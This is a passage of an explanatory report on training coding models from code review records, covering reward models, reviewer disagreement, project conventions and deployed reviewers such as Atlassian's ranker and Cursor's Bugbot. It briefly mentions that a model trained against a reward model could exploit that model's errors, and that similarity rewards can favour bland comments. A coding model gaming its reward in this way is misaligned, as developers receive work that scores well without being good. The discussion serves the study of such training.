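# Learning from code review when reviewers disagree and projects have different conventions

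## How code review becomes training signal, and where reviewers conflict

In code review, developers read and comment on a colleague's change to a program before it takes effect. Today this mostly happens through pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code in a project's repository, where its files and their history are stored. Other developers review a pull request before a maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse changes, merges it. Reviewers look for bugs, enforce the project's standards, and pass on knowledge of how its parts fit together.

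Code review leaves a written record that is useful for training. When a reviewer objects to a piece of code and the author rewrites it, both the objection and the revision are saved. People who build coding models (language models that write or edit programs) can therefore use review-derived supervision, meaning training signal from review comments, requests for changes and the revisions that follow. But reviewers contradict each other, and one project may require what another forbids.

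### What a review leaves behind

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a review usually goes. The author opens a pull request with a title and a summary. Reviewers read the changed lines and leave comments, questions and suggestions. They then approve the request, reject it, or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the author adds new commits (saved sets of edits) to the same pull request and the reviewers look again.

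Code review tools store each step of a review. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make on that platform: "Comment" leaves feedback without approving the change or requesting changes, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" flags issues the author should address first. Line comments and the replies to them appear in the pull request's timeline. Someone collecting training data can therefore recover the code before each comment, the comment, the code after it, and whether the change was merged.

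Gerrit, another review tool, uses numeric votes. On the default scale in Gerrit's *Review Labels*, −2 blocks a merge and +2 permits it. A −1 means the reviewer would prefer not to merge the change as it stands but can live with it if another reviewer accepts it. Each project can define the scale differently, so the same vote may have different meanings across projects. The configuration in OpenDev's *Merge "doc/gerrit : update to submit-requirements"* describes −1 as meaning that the patch needs further work before it can be merged. Neither kind of −1 blocks the merge, but pooling them would put mild objections and demands for more work under the same label.

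Approvals can be ambiguous too. Google asks for three kinds of approval for a change: a colleague confirms that the code is correct and easy to understand, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and an engineer the company has certified in the programming language checks its style. Usually one person gives all three, so an outsider who sees a single approval cannot tell which check the reviewer focused on most.

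Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests went through review without any comment. They also describe overloaded reviewers who approve changes with little scrutiny to clear their queue. An approval without comment may therefore mean the reviewer liked the code or had no time to read it.

### Three uses of the records

The simplest use of code review data is imitation. Developers train a model to write the comment a human wrote about a code change, or to produce the revised code from the old code and the comment, a task known as code refinement. Raw comments are poor training data, so much of the work goes into selecting them. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) compares models trained on a full set of comments with models trained on a distilled set, in which a high proportion of the comments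 can lead to effective fixes. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) uses a large language model to curate comments, which improves both comment generation and code refinement. Such filters remove poor comments but do little about contradictory ones. If two reviewers make opposite requests and both developers comply, both comments led to a change, so the filter keeps both.

The next use of code review is to train on comparisons instead of examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Trainers can therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which learns from these human judgements to score outputs. The scores then guide the training of another model. Code review naturally produces such comparisons, because the revision is preferred to the version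 the reviewer objected to.

In three published systems, a program ranks the reviews, and human reviewers' preferences enter only indirectly. For *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), a language model scored each issue in machine-written reviews from 0 to 10. The developers then paired issues of the same type whose scores were far enough apart, which gave them 8,400 pairs from 5,000 code changes. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) takes a model that has already learned to imitate comments and trains it further with rewards. The better of these rewards came from CrystalBLEU, an automatic measure of textual overlap. Because no fixed rule decides whether a review is right, *Sphinx* (2026) uses a checklist drawn from the code change itself, though longer comments tend to satisfy more items.

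The final decision to merge or refuse a pull request is a weak label. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests from coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. In that sample, a refusal could reflect a constraint in the team's workflow or a decision that nobody wrote down, and a merge could depend heavily on human repairs.

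The third use puts guidance in the model's context without changing the model. Many repositories now carry files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for coding agents. In the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74.4% of repositories had rules about code conventions and quality. Much of what reviewers enforce is never written in these files, and some researchers try to recover it. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers written and unwritten norms from a repository, checks them against evidence there, and gives them to an agent. Across 121 tasks and three models, agents with the norms passed functional tests 5.79 to 9.09 percentage points more often than agents without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Learning to Commit* (2026) instead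 has the agent distil skills from a project's past changes before it writes a new one. Its code fitted the project better on later, unseen tasks, though the test covered a single repository.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a and b are two versions of the same piece of code, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. The chance that a reviewer picks a over b depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 for a gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

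Training infers the scores from the reviewers' choices. It adjusts r to make those choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same task. The trainers then train the coding model to produce high-scoring output, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

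The score r(a) is short for r(x, a), where x is the context that the reward model receives: the task, the surrounding code, and whatever else its developers include. If x contains neither the repository's name nor the reviewer's, version a gets the same score for everyone. Hidden context is anything that changes a person's judgement but is left out of x. Liu and colleagues call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The formula allows for noise, because it predicts choices only with some probability, but it can't represent people who reliably want different things unless x identifies them.

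### Two repositories and two reviewers

Suppose two repositories, P and Q, each have a function that looks up a customer by number. If no customer matches, P's convention is to raise an exception, which interrupts the program's normal flow until other code handles it. Q's convention is to return an error value, which the calling code must check. In P, an author submits a version that returns an error value, a maintainer asks for an exception, and the author complies. In Q, an author submits a version that raises an exception and changes it to return an error value at a maintainer's request. Anyone who collects both reviews has two comparisons of nearly identical code, one favoring the exception and the other favoring the error value.

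C++ programmers disagree about whether to use exceptions. ISO C++'s *Exceptions and Error Handling* recommends them as simpler and less likely to let errors slip by. Its main argument is that when a problem arises ten calls deep, an exception travels straight up to the function that can deal with it, whereas an error value needs hand-written code at every level in between. Schwartz explains in *Style Guides and Rules* that Google forbids exceptions in its C++ code, and she explicitly says that "good" and "bad" in such matters depend on what an organisation cares about. Even the ISO C++ page accepts a ban for flight-control software, where Bjarne Stroustrup's rules prohibit exceptions because programmers could not guarantee response times with them.

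In P, two maintainers share the reviewing. Ana asks authors to break long functions into short helper functions. Ben asks them to keep the code inline so he can read it from top to bottom. P has no rule on this, so the request an author gets depends on which maintainer picks up the pull request.

### Four sources of conflict

In the records, these episodes all look the same, with a comment followed by a revision. But the conflicts behind them differ in kind, and one useful way to distinguish them is by the information that would resolve each one.

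Sometimes a reviewer is mistaken. Ana objects that a lookup in P ignores failures because she has missed that a function it calls already raises the exception. If the author shows her the line, she withdraws the comment. If the author is new and complies anyway, the wrong comment enters the data with a revision that makes it look correct. Mistakes of omission are harder to spot. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were approved. In a training set, each of those approvals would label faulty code as good.

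P and Q disagree because they work in different repositories. Neither maintainer is wrong, and each would probably give the other's answer if they swapped projects. The exception rule is a project convention, a practice that a repository's contributors are expected to follow, whether it is documented or only visible in the code. Conventions also cover reviewing itself. In the census of agent instructions, 7.0% of the code-review rules ask reviewers to check style and 7.7% tell them not to nitpick it, so whether Ana should comment on a function's length depends partly on which repository she is working in.

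Naming the repository does not help with Ana and Ben, who both work in P. They differ in taste. Each has a preference that the project does not require, and only the reviewer's name predicts which request a change will receive. Google tells its reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal opinion, and to suggest them only where they make code easier to understand or better at its job. The rule is sensible, but it does not settle this disagreement, because Ana sincerely believes that short functions are easier to understand, and Ben believes the same of inline code. Such beliefs can conflict over much of what reviewers ask for. One study that Kamalı and colleagues cite classified over 1,400 changes that authors made in response to review, and found that 75% concerned maintainability and the rest concerned what the code does.

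Ben's decisions can also vary from day to day. On Monday he sends back a helper function, and on Friday, with a dozen requests waiting, he approves one just like it. No label on the repository or the reviewer would have predicted the difference. A trainer can at best collect many of Ben's choices and estimate how often he goes each way. This is the variation that the Bradley–Terry formula describes well.

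Real comments are harder to sort than this. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of developers' replies to the AI reviewing tool CodeRabbit, counts 17,500 of the tool's reviews, or 56.3%, as rejected. These include both reviews that were wrong and reviews that went against the developer's preferences or intentions. Telling the two apart required reading the replies, with labels such as "developer preference" for the second kind. The line between taste and convention also shifts. Schwartz describes a hierarchy in which a file's norms take precedence over the team's, the team's over the project's, and the project's over those of the whole codebase. If Ana reviews everything in one directory for three years, her taste becomes the norm there, and a newcomer who ignores it breaks an unwritten convention.

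The choice of training method implies a guess about how often each kind of conflict occurs, though the frequency has to be measured. People who fit a single reward model to the judgements of all reviewers and projects expect agreement to outweigh conflict. Project-conditioned training also gives the model the name of the repository, so it can learn to raise exceptions in P and return error values in Q. Reviewer-conditioned training adds the reviewer's identity, so Ana's and Ben's requests no longer contradict each other. Another method gives experienced reviewers more weight, on the view that someone who has written or reviewed much of a module is more likely to be right about it.

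## The case for one shared reward

The simplest response to contradictory reviews is to pool them and train a single shared reward on everyone's judgements, without marking in the training data who made each one. Pooling has advantages, even if it sounds crude when P wants exceptions and Q wants error values. At least one large company has run a shared model across its whole codebase.

### What pooling buys

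Most repositories have too few reviews to learn from. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou et al., 2026) describes a reviewing tool that Atlassian ran on more than 1,900 of its own repositories over a year. The tool wrote over 54,000 comments, or about 28 per repository. That is very little evidence about any one team's preferences, but together the comments are enough to train a useful model.

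Pooling also cancels random errors. Suppose reviewers prefer the better of two versions 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. After 10 comparisons, the better version fails to win a majority about 15% of the time. After 1,000, this practically never happens. Averaging therefore removes the effect of Ben's inconsistency between Monday and Friday. It doesn't help with P and Q, because their maintainers are not making mistakes. There, the pooled score moves towards something like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others.

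Many defects are mistakes in any project. A password written into the source code is a defect in both P and Q, and Ana and Ben would both flag it. What a model learns from one such review applies to every repository, so training a separate model for each project would discard most of the relevant evidence.

A shared reward also works on a project's first day. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues point out that tools that look up similar past comments suit mature projects but are of little use to new ones.

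A shared reward also gives some protection from a team's bad habits. Suppose Q's reviewers have for years approved code that ignores failed lookups. A reward learned from Q alone would not penalise this, but one trained on many projects would, because reviewers elsewhere object to it. This effect has not yet been measured, and the argument fails for any bad habit that most teams share.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

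Atlassian's tool uses a general-purpose language model to write candidate comments from the changed lines, the pull request's title and description, and the linked work item. A much smaller model, the comment ranker, then selects which comments to post. Atlassian built the ranker by further training ModernBERT, an open-source language model suited to classifying text, on records of how its engineers had responded to earlier comments.

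Each training example is a comment labeled by whether the code's author changed the commented line after the comment appeared. The share of comments followed by such a change is the resolution rate, which other companies define slightly differently. The trained ranker scores each new comment between 0 and 1, and the tool posts the comment only if its score passes a threshold that Atlassian chose through live A/B tests.

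The ranker scores a comment from its text alone, without the code or the names of the repository and author. A request to raise an exception instead of returning an error value therefore gets the same score in P as in Q. The ranker selects comments and does not train the model that writes them, but otherwise it is a fully shared reward.

Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories, and about 40% of the comments it let through led to a change. When the company switched the tool on for all its repositories, the rate fell to about 33%. Atlassian then retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from across the company, and the rate returned to about 40%. Atlassian reports a rate of about 45% for comments by its human engineers.

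The fall suggests that teams differ in which comments they act on, since a ranker fitted to some teams did worse on the rest. The recovery suggests that one model can cover those differences if its training data includes every team. But the new teams might act on fewer comments of any kind, which would explain the fall without any difference in preferences. Retraining changed both the number of comments and the range of repositories they came from, so either change could explain the recovery. Training a ranker on 10,000 comments drawn from all the repositories would have separated the two effects. The 40% average could also come from 50% in half the repositories and 30% in the other half. Atlassian does not give the breakdown by repository needed to show whether teams with unusual conventions were served worse.

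A ranker trained on whether authors resolve comments learns to prefer comments that are easy to act on. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports resolution rates between 36% and 43% for comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. Authors were less likely to resolve design comments straight away, because those often need broader changes or more discussion.

All of these figures come from Atlassian. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give similar ones in a conference paper, 38.70% for the tool and 44.45% for humans, but they work at Atlassian too, and their data come from private repositories. The evidence that a shared model carries over to outside customers is mixed. Atlassian reports better results for its 400 or more outside customers than for its own staff, but its *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports a resolution rate of only 31.92% for the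 tool's ordinary version in a later experiment on outside customers' pull requests. The underlying language model had changed by then, and the mix of customers may have changed as well.

### Rewards that train the reviewer

A shared reward can also train the model that writes the comments. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* does this with a system called CoRAL. Its developers took 176,616 review rounds from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Each round is one reviewer's comment with the code before and after it. Once CodeLlama-7B, an open model for code, had learned to imitate the comments, it wrote its own and earned a reward for each:

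reward = s − λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, and λ sets its weight. The developers tried two kinds of score, s. The first is the similarity in meaning between the generated comment and the human's. For the second, another model revises the code by following the generated comment, and s rises as that revision gets closer to the one the code's author made. The developers measured closeness by either the revising model's prediction error or CrystalBLEU.

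The median BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the human comment on a scale up to 100, was 7.05 after imitation alone, 7.31 with the prediction-error reward, 7.68 with the similarity reward and 8.67 with the CrystalBLEU reward. OpenAI's o3-mini model also compared 1,000 pairs of comments, and it chose the CrystalBLEU version over the imitation model's in 70% of them and the imitation model's in 25%. In a check on 100 pairs, its choice matched a human's 76% of the time. So the reward helped, although even the best-scoring model's comments typically shared few words with the reviewers' comments.

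*CRScore++* (Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé, 2025) leaves out the human comments. Its reward combines an AI judge with static analysis tools, programs that look for problems in code without running it. In the first stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis and a review of each of 20,888 Python changes, using the tools' warnings. Two smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to imitate these. In the second stage, the smaller models wrote 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes. GPT-4o mini scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance, and Kapadnis and colleagues paired reviews whose scores differed by at least 2.

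They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r(a) with

β · log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the model assigns to review a, π₀(a) is the probability it assigned before this stage, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training raises the probability of the preferred review relative to the other one.

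For the 7-billion-parameter model, comprehensiveness on Python rose from 0.41 to 0.69 and relevance from 0.43 to 0.65, while conciseness fell from 0.62 to 0.57. Although it was trained only on Python, the model scored 0.67 for comprehensiveness on Java and 0.65 on JavaScript. This is the best evidence from either system that some of what makes a good review applies across very different code. However, GPT-4o mini was the teacher, scorer and final evaluator, so the gains partly reflect how well the small models learned to match its preferences. Human raters who scored reviews of about 100 changes broadly agreed, finding the reviews more comprehensive but less concise after the second stage.

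Kapadnis and colleagues also trained models on the scraped human comments, and those did worse than models with no extra training. In the larger model, comprehensiveness was 0.12 with this training and 0.41 without it. They attribute this to noise in the comments. The test may exaggerate the problem, since a human comment usually makes one point and the judge was checking coverage of a whole list. Even so, the result limits the claim that errors average out. They average out when a model learns a score from many judgements, but a model that imitates comments also learns to write the bad ones.

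### One reviewer as the only correct one

CoRAL's similarity reward compares each generated comment with the one comment that a reviewer happened to write, and so treats that reviewer as the only correct one. This weakness is known as the single-reference problem. CoRAL handles a mild form of it by comparing meanings instead of matching words. In its example, the reviewer asks the author to move a declaration outside a loop, and the model suggests initialising the variable before the loop. Both comments ask for the same edit, but a reward for matching words would penalise the model's comment.

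Scoring a model's comment by its similarity to the reviewer's doesn't help when two good reviewers would have raised different points. Suppose Ana reviews a long function in project P and asks the author to split it up, while the model correctly points out that the function crashes on an empty list. The model's comment gets a low score because it doesn't resemble Ana's. Comparing the revised code instead has the same flaw. The author did what Ana asked, so a comment that leads to a different improvement still scores low.

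A worse problem than unfair scores is that training can favour bland comments that neither reviewer would have made. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to review the function, and Ben would ask for inline code. Each reviewer's comment has similarity 1 to itself and 0.2 to the other's. If the model writes exactly what either of them would write, it earns (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 on average. If it writes something vague such as "consider restructuring this for readability", which might have similarity 0.7 to both, it earns 0.7. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever reviewers differ and the similarity measure gives partial credit.

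Scoring review comments against a single reference probably misses many that are worth making. In Atlassian's offline test, only about 6% to 7% of the tool's comments matched reference comments that humans had checked, but on live pull requests, authors acted on roughly a third. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different code and an author may edit a line for unrelated reasons.

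CRScore++ avoids the problem by having GPT-4o mini list the points that a good review should cover, with help from the analysis tools. This makes one model and its tools the standard instead of a single human reviewer. The Python tool flags "Long Method", among other patterns, so the reward leans towards Ana's side of her disagreement with Ben in every repository.

### A shared reward for correctness only

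Developers can keep much of the benefit and avoid much of the conflict by sharing less. Under this narrower proposal, the shared reward covers correctness, on which reviewers are most likely to agree, and each project decides about style. OpenAI's code reviewer comes close to this in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained it to make few comments and to make them count. They want comments that maximise

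P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

A style comment that saves the project one minute but takes the author two minutes to check has a value of −1 minute, even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues say that stylistic comments can have negative value for this reason, and give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. But they want projects to be able to change the balance through instructions in AGENTS.md. So the shared training focuses on serious errors, and projects supply their local preferences in the context.

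They also argue against using one model both as a training reward and as a reviewer for people. False alarms are tolerable in a reward for training a code generator, and the reward can use extra information about the task. A reviewer of real pull requests has to work with incomplete specifications and changing conventions. A generator trained on an over-sensitive reward might write cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. That figure can't be compared directly with Atlassian's 40%, because the tools, users and definitions differ.

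*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) provides some numbers on how much a correctness-only reward would give up. It trains reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of code versions, many from before and after a change on GitHub. The pairs cover five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability combined. The model receives a prompt p that can name the criterion, so the Bradley–Terry score becomes r(p, x, a), and the same code can score well for speed and badly for readability. In training, 65% of the pairs came with one criterion, 20% with all five and 15% with none.

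Their pooled 8-billion-parameter model chose the preferred version 91.8% of the time on correctness and 86.1% on readability. The same model trained only on correctness pairs did nearly as well on correctness, at 90.3%, but reached only 62.3% on readability, where guessing would give 50%. A version trained only on readability reached 71.1% on readability, 15 points below the pooled model. Part of that gap may come from having fewer examples, but it is still strong evidence for pooling different kinds of judgement.

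Another of their experiments held the amount of data fixed at 50,000 pairs. A model trained only on Python was slightly better on Python than one trained on all eight languages (86.0% against 85.2%) but much worse on average (78.6% against 85.3%). Training on the full pooled dataset raised accuracy on Python to 88.8%, so pooling's advantage on Python came from the larger amount of data. We can't assume that repositories behave like languages, but if they do, a project with enough reviews of its own might do better without the pool.

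These results are limited evidence about disagreement. The GitHub test pairs came from repositories outside the training set, which is a fair test of transfer. But Paul and colleagues used several language models to discard changes with mixed or unclear purposes, and kept only changes from merged pull requests that nobody had later reverted. That probably removed many of the changes that reviewers would argue about, so a score of 86% on the remaining pairs doesn't mean that reviewers agree on readability.

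Rewarding only correctness ignores maintainability, which is the subject of most changes that authors make in response to review. Correctness also depends partly on a project's conventions. If new code in Q raises an exception and every caller checks only for an error value, the program crashes. The exception would have been correct in P, so even a reward for correctness must take the repository into account.

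### Conventions in the surrounding code

A shared reward can take conventions into account, contrary to the main objection to it, because sharing the weights and training data doesn't limit the input. If x contains the files around the change, a shared model can see from them that the other lookups in Q return an error value, and score new code higher when it does the same. It doesn't need the repository's name or separate weights. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did with only the changed lines. They tested for errors, not conventions, but the mechanism would be the same.

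The most direct evidence comes from the Atlassian experiment on outside customers, run from 5 to 12 March 2026. Atlassian gave its reviewer material from a similar past pull request in the same repository, while the model's weights stayed the same for everyone. The resolution rate was 31.92% without the extra material (7,777 runs), 36.86% with the past code changes alone, and 41.90% with the code changes and the review comments on them (875 runs). In one case the reviewer learned from an earlier change to sensor firmware which of two nearly identical type declarations the team used, which it could not have learned from the current code.

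The size of the gain is uncertain. The tool finds a sufficiently similar past pull request only for a minority of changes, and Atlassian doesn't report whether it restricted the 7,777 comparison runs to changes with such a match. If it didn't, part of the gain could come from the kind of project that has a long, well-documented history.

Atlassian also tried material from other repositories but rejected it, saying that foreign file names and frameworks added noise. The quantitative evidence for that decision is weak. Precision, the share of comments that matched a reference, rose from 5.9% to 8.3% with material from the same repository and from 5.6% to 8.0% when the tool could draw on others, and neither rise was statistically significant. Of the several measures Atlassian tested, only the share of perfect matches clearly favoured the same repository. Its two case studies do support the decision.

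So a shared model can follow a project's conventions if its input includes them. Two of the shared systems lacked that information. The comment ranker gets only the comment's text, and CoRAL's comment writer gets only the changed lines. Atlassian plans to add the code change and other signals to the ranker's input. Some developers go further and store what their tools learn about a project, as the coding tool Cursor does with rules learned from past reviews.

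Showing the model more of the repository also weakens one of the arguments for sharing. If Q's existing code ignores failed lookups, a reward that favours consistency with the surrounding code will favour ignoring them too. The reward's developers have to decide how far local practice may override what reviewers elsewhere object to, and the right answer is probably different for error handling than for naming. The surrounding code is little help with Ana and Ben's disagreement, because P contains both her short helpers and his long functions, and a new change could match either.

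## The case for learning each project's conventions

Some conventions aren't visible in the files around a change, so a model can read all the neighbouring code and still break them. He and colleagues give an example from Jinja, a Python library that fills templates with data. Under Jinja's contribution guide, every code change should come with an entry in the changelog, the file that lists what is new in each version. A coding agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash was asked to add an option to one of Jinja's functions. It did so, added tests and updated the documentation inside the code, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But it left out the changelog entry, which the task description hadn't mentioned.

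This patch would get the maximum test-based reward, but a Jinja maintainer would probably ask for changes. Project-conditioned learning tries to correct this mismatch by letting the model's judgement depend on the repository.

### Why conventions are worth learning

Learning a project's conventions from reviews is better than learning one reviewer's taste. The team has the authority to set conventions, other reviewers enforce them, and they usually outlast the current reviewers. If every maintainer of project Q asks for error values, each new review confirms what the earlier ones taught.

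A project-conditioned reward doesn't have to give up the benefits of pooling. One way to write it is

r(k, x, a) = s(x, a) + d(k, x, a)

where k is the repository, s is a shared score learned from all projects, and d is the project's departure from it. Suppose s rates the exception and the error value equally. In P, d adds 1 to the exception and takes 1 from the error value, so the exception leads by 2 and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that P's maintainers will choose it 88% of the time. In Q, d has the opposite signs. If training also penalises large values of d, a project with few reviews stays close to the shared score, and a project with many can move away from it.

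Real projects do have conflicting conventions. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 mandatory requirements from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a small program to check each one. Django, a framework for building websites, requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one, so no single rule about commit messages can satisfy both projects.

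Only 12 of the 823 requirements (1.5%) resembled a requirement in another project. That figure probably understates the overlap, because Dang and colleagues measured resemblance by shared words, and two projects can state the same requirement in different words. The census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found that 36.7% of the instruction files with rules on commit messages specified the same published format, Conventional Commits. So a model can learn some conventions once for many projects, but it has to learn others project by project.

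Dang and colleagues then gave four models 500 tasks under two agent programs. The agents solved more than 80% of the tasks but violated 43.1% of the requirements that applied. Some of those violations may be false alarms from the checking programs, since two human annotators accepted only 87.2% of the 150 violations they inspected. About half of the violations happened while the agent was working, for example when it ran the tests in a way the project doesn't allow. A reviewer who sees only the finished patch would miss most of these, so training on code review could not teach a model to avoid them.

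### Evidence from reviews

If conventions matter to reviewers, review should move patches towards them. Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021), in *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, tested this on 27,736 reviewed patches from OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computing services. They used a simple language model that predicts each token (a word or symbol of code) from the few before it, and scored patches by cross-entropy:

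H = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(token i | the n − 1 tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the patch, and n ranged from 3 to 9. A low H means that the patch repeats patterns the project has already accepted. H tended to be lower after review than before it, most clearly for Python, and accepted patches had lower H than abandoned ones.

This is consistent with human reviewers enforcing conventions, but it doesn't show that they do. A developer who revises a patch for any reason may call more of the project's own functions, which also lowers H. The measure doesn't distinguish a deliberate convention from a habit that people copied.

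Reviewers bring knowledge of the wider project to a patch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on pull requests by coding agents and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, which he considers an underestimate. In one comment, a reviewer told the agent that a different function, defined elsewhere in the repository, was the more common choice. Farrag also cites work in which the repository accounts for a large share of the variation in how smoothly pull requests get merged, even after controlling for its size and age.

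*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* shows how often an automated reviewer's comments don't fit a project. It covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 repositories, of which developers rejected 17,500. Of the rejected comments, 58.0% were invalid, mostly because the tool had reported a problem that didn't exist. The other 42.0%, nearly a quarter of all the comments, were valid but went against how the developers wanted to work. Among comments on maintainability and similar long-term concerns, developers rejected 31.6% for poor fit and 25.1% as invalid. Among comments on how the code functions, they rejected more as invalid than for poor fit.

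Project-conditioned learning could remove only some of the 42.0%, because neither part of that category is specifically about project conventions. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had accepted an imperfect solution on purpose, as when CodeRabbit suggested error handling and the developer replied that a prototype didn't need any. In another 18.3%, the developer preferred the code as it was. A rule file for the project would help with some of these, but whether code is a prototype depends on the change, and a preference may belong to one developer. Some of the invalid comments, however, came from missing project knowledge. CodeRabbit warned about an endless loop in one repository because it lacked the information that the server there decides when to stop.

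The share of rejections due to poor fit rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month over two years. The researchers conclude that the tool improved technically but still didn't adapt to developers' intentions. But the overall rejection rate was falling by about 0.5 percentage points a month, so the share of all comments rejected for poor fit may hardly have changed. Most of the rise came from deliberate trade-offs, while the share of rejections for personal preference showed no significant trend.

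The study has two further limits. The researchers counted only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the tool's 332,693 inline comments, and an annoyed developer may be more likely to reply than one who quietly makes the change. They also labelled fewer than 300 comments by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label the rest, though its labels agreed substantially with theirs.

### Bugbot's learned rules

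The systems companies have deployed turn review feedback into written rules that the model reads, instead of training a reward of the form above. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how this works in Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer.

Bugbot collects signals from each merged pull request. Developers can downvote its comments, reply to explain what was wrong with them, or comment on problems it missed. Bugbot uses these signals to write candidate rules, which it keeps testing against new pull requests. A candidate influences reviews only after it has gathered enough support and Bugbot has made it active. Bugbot can disable an active rule that starts to draw consistently negative reactions, and developers can edit or delete rules themselves.

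In Q, this might start with Bugbot suggesting an exception for a failed lookup. A maintainer downvotes the comment and replies that the project returns error values. Bugbot drafts this as a rule, and similar replies on later pull requests activate it. If Q's team switched to exceptions a year later, developers would start downvoting comments based on the old rule, and Bugbot would turn it off. Zhao doesn't say how much support a rule needs or whether it must come from more than one person, so one persistent commenter might be able to set a rule for the whole team.

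When Zhao wrote, more than 110,000 repositories had learning turned on and Bugbot had produced more than 44,000 rules. That is about 0.4 rules per repository, so most probably had none.

Cursor reports that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot identified in July 2025 and 78.13% in a later count of 50,310 pull requests. These are the company's own figures, from public repositories only, and in the later count a language model judged whether each comment had been dealt with by the time of the merge. They provide almost no evidence about learned rules. Zhao writes that all improvements up to that point had come from offline experiments, in which Cursor changed Bugbot and kept the change if the resolution rate went up. Cursor's release note, *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, also lists several other changes released with the rules, including access to outside tools. Cursor could measure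 the effect of the rules by switching them off in a random half of the repositories and comparing the two halves.

Comparing the figures with those from independent work also requires care. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,791 comments by coding agents, counts a comment as resolved only if someone on the project marks the discussion as resolved. If a developer fixes the bug but forgets to do this, Cursor counts the comment as a success and the study counts it as a failure.

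### Rules that engineers write

The framework in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), published in July, leaves to people the decisions that Bugbot automates. It has five steps:

1. The agent writes or changes code.
2. It checks its work against a self-review checklist.
3. A human reviewer comments on the code.
4. If the comment is accepted and points to a mistake that could happen again elsewhere, an engineer adds a rule to the project's instruction file.
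5. The agent loads the updated file at the start of every later session.

In one case, a reviewer noticed that the agent had set up a new internal connection without adding it to the list of connections that the project's security policy allows. The resulting rule records what it applies to, what the agent must do, the reason, the date and the review comment it came from, and the checklist has a matching item. The engineer who received the comment decides whether it deserves a rule, and changes to the file go through a pull request so colleagues can object.

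The team found one conflict between its rules. An early rule required code to always close a certain kind of resource after use, but a later one prohibited closing resources of that kind if they were connections from a shared factory. The team added an exception to the first rule. This was easy because the question had a factual answer that the team could look up in the framework's documentation. A conflict between a rule from Ana and a rule from Ben would have no such answer.

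The team tracked nine kinds of mistake after writing rules against them and saw none again in 74 "session-exposures", which seem to count each later session once for each rule already in force. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 74 were independent trials, zero recurrences would be compatible with a true recurrence rate of about 4%. They weren't independent, since they came from only 11 sessions over four weeks. A session also counts even if the agent had no occasion to make the mistake. There was no control group, so we don't know how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules. The paper also describes the rules as derived from review feedback, but it attributes only 39% of the first 18 to human reviewers.

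Not all of the rules are conventions either. One corrects a Boolean logic error that would be wrong in any repository. A shared model should learn that kind of lesson once, and a better base model may make the rule unnecessary.

### What survives the rewriting

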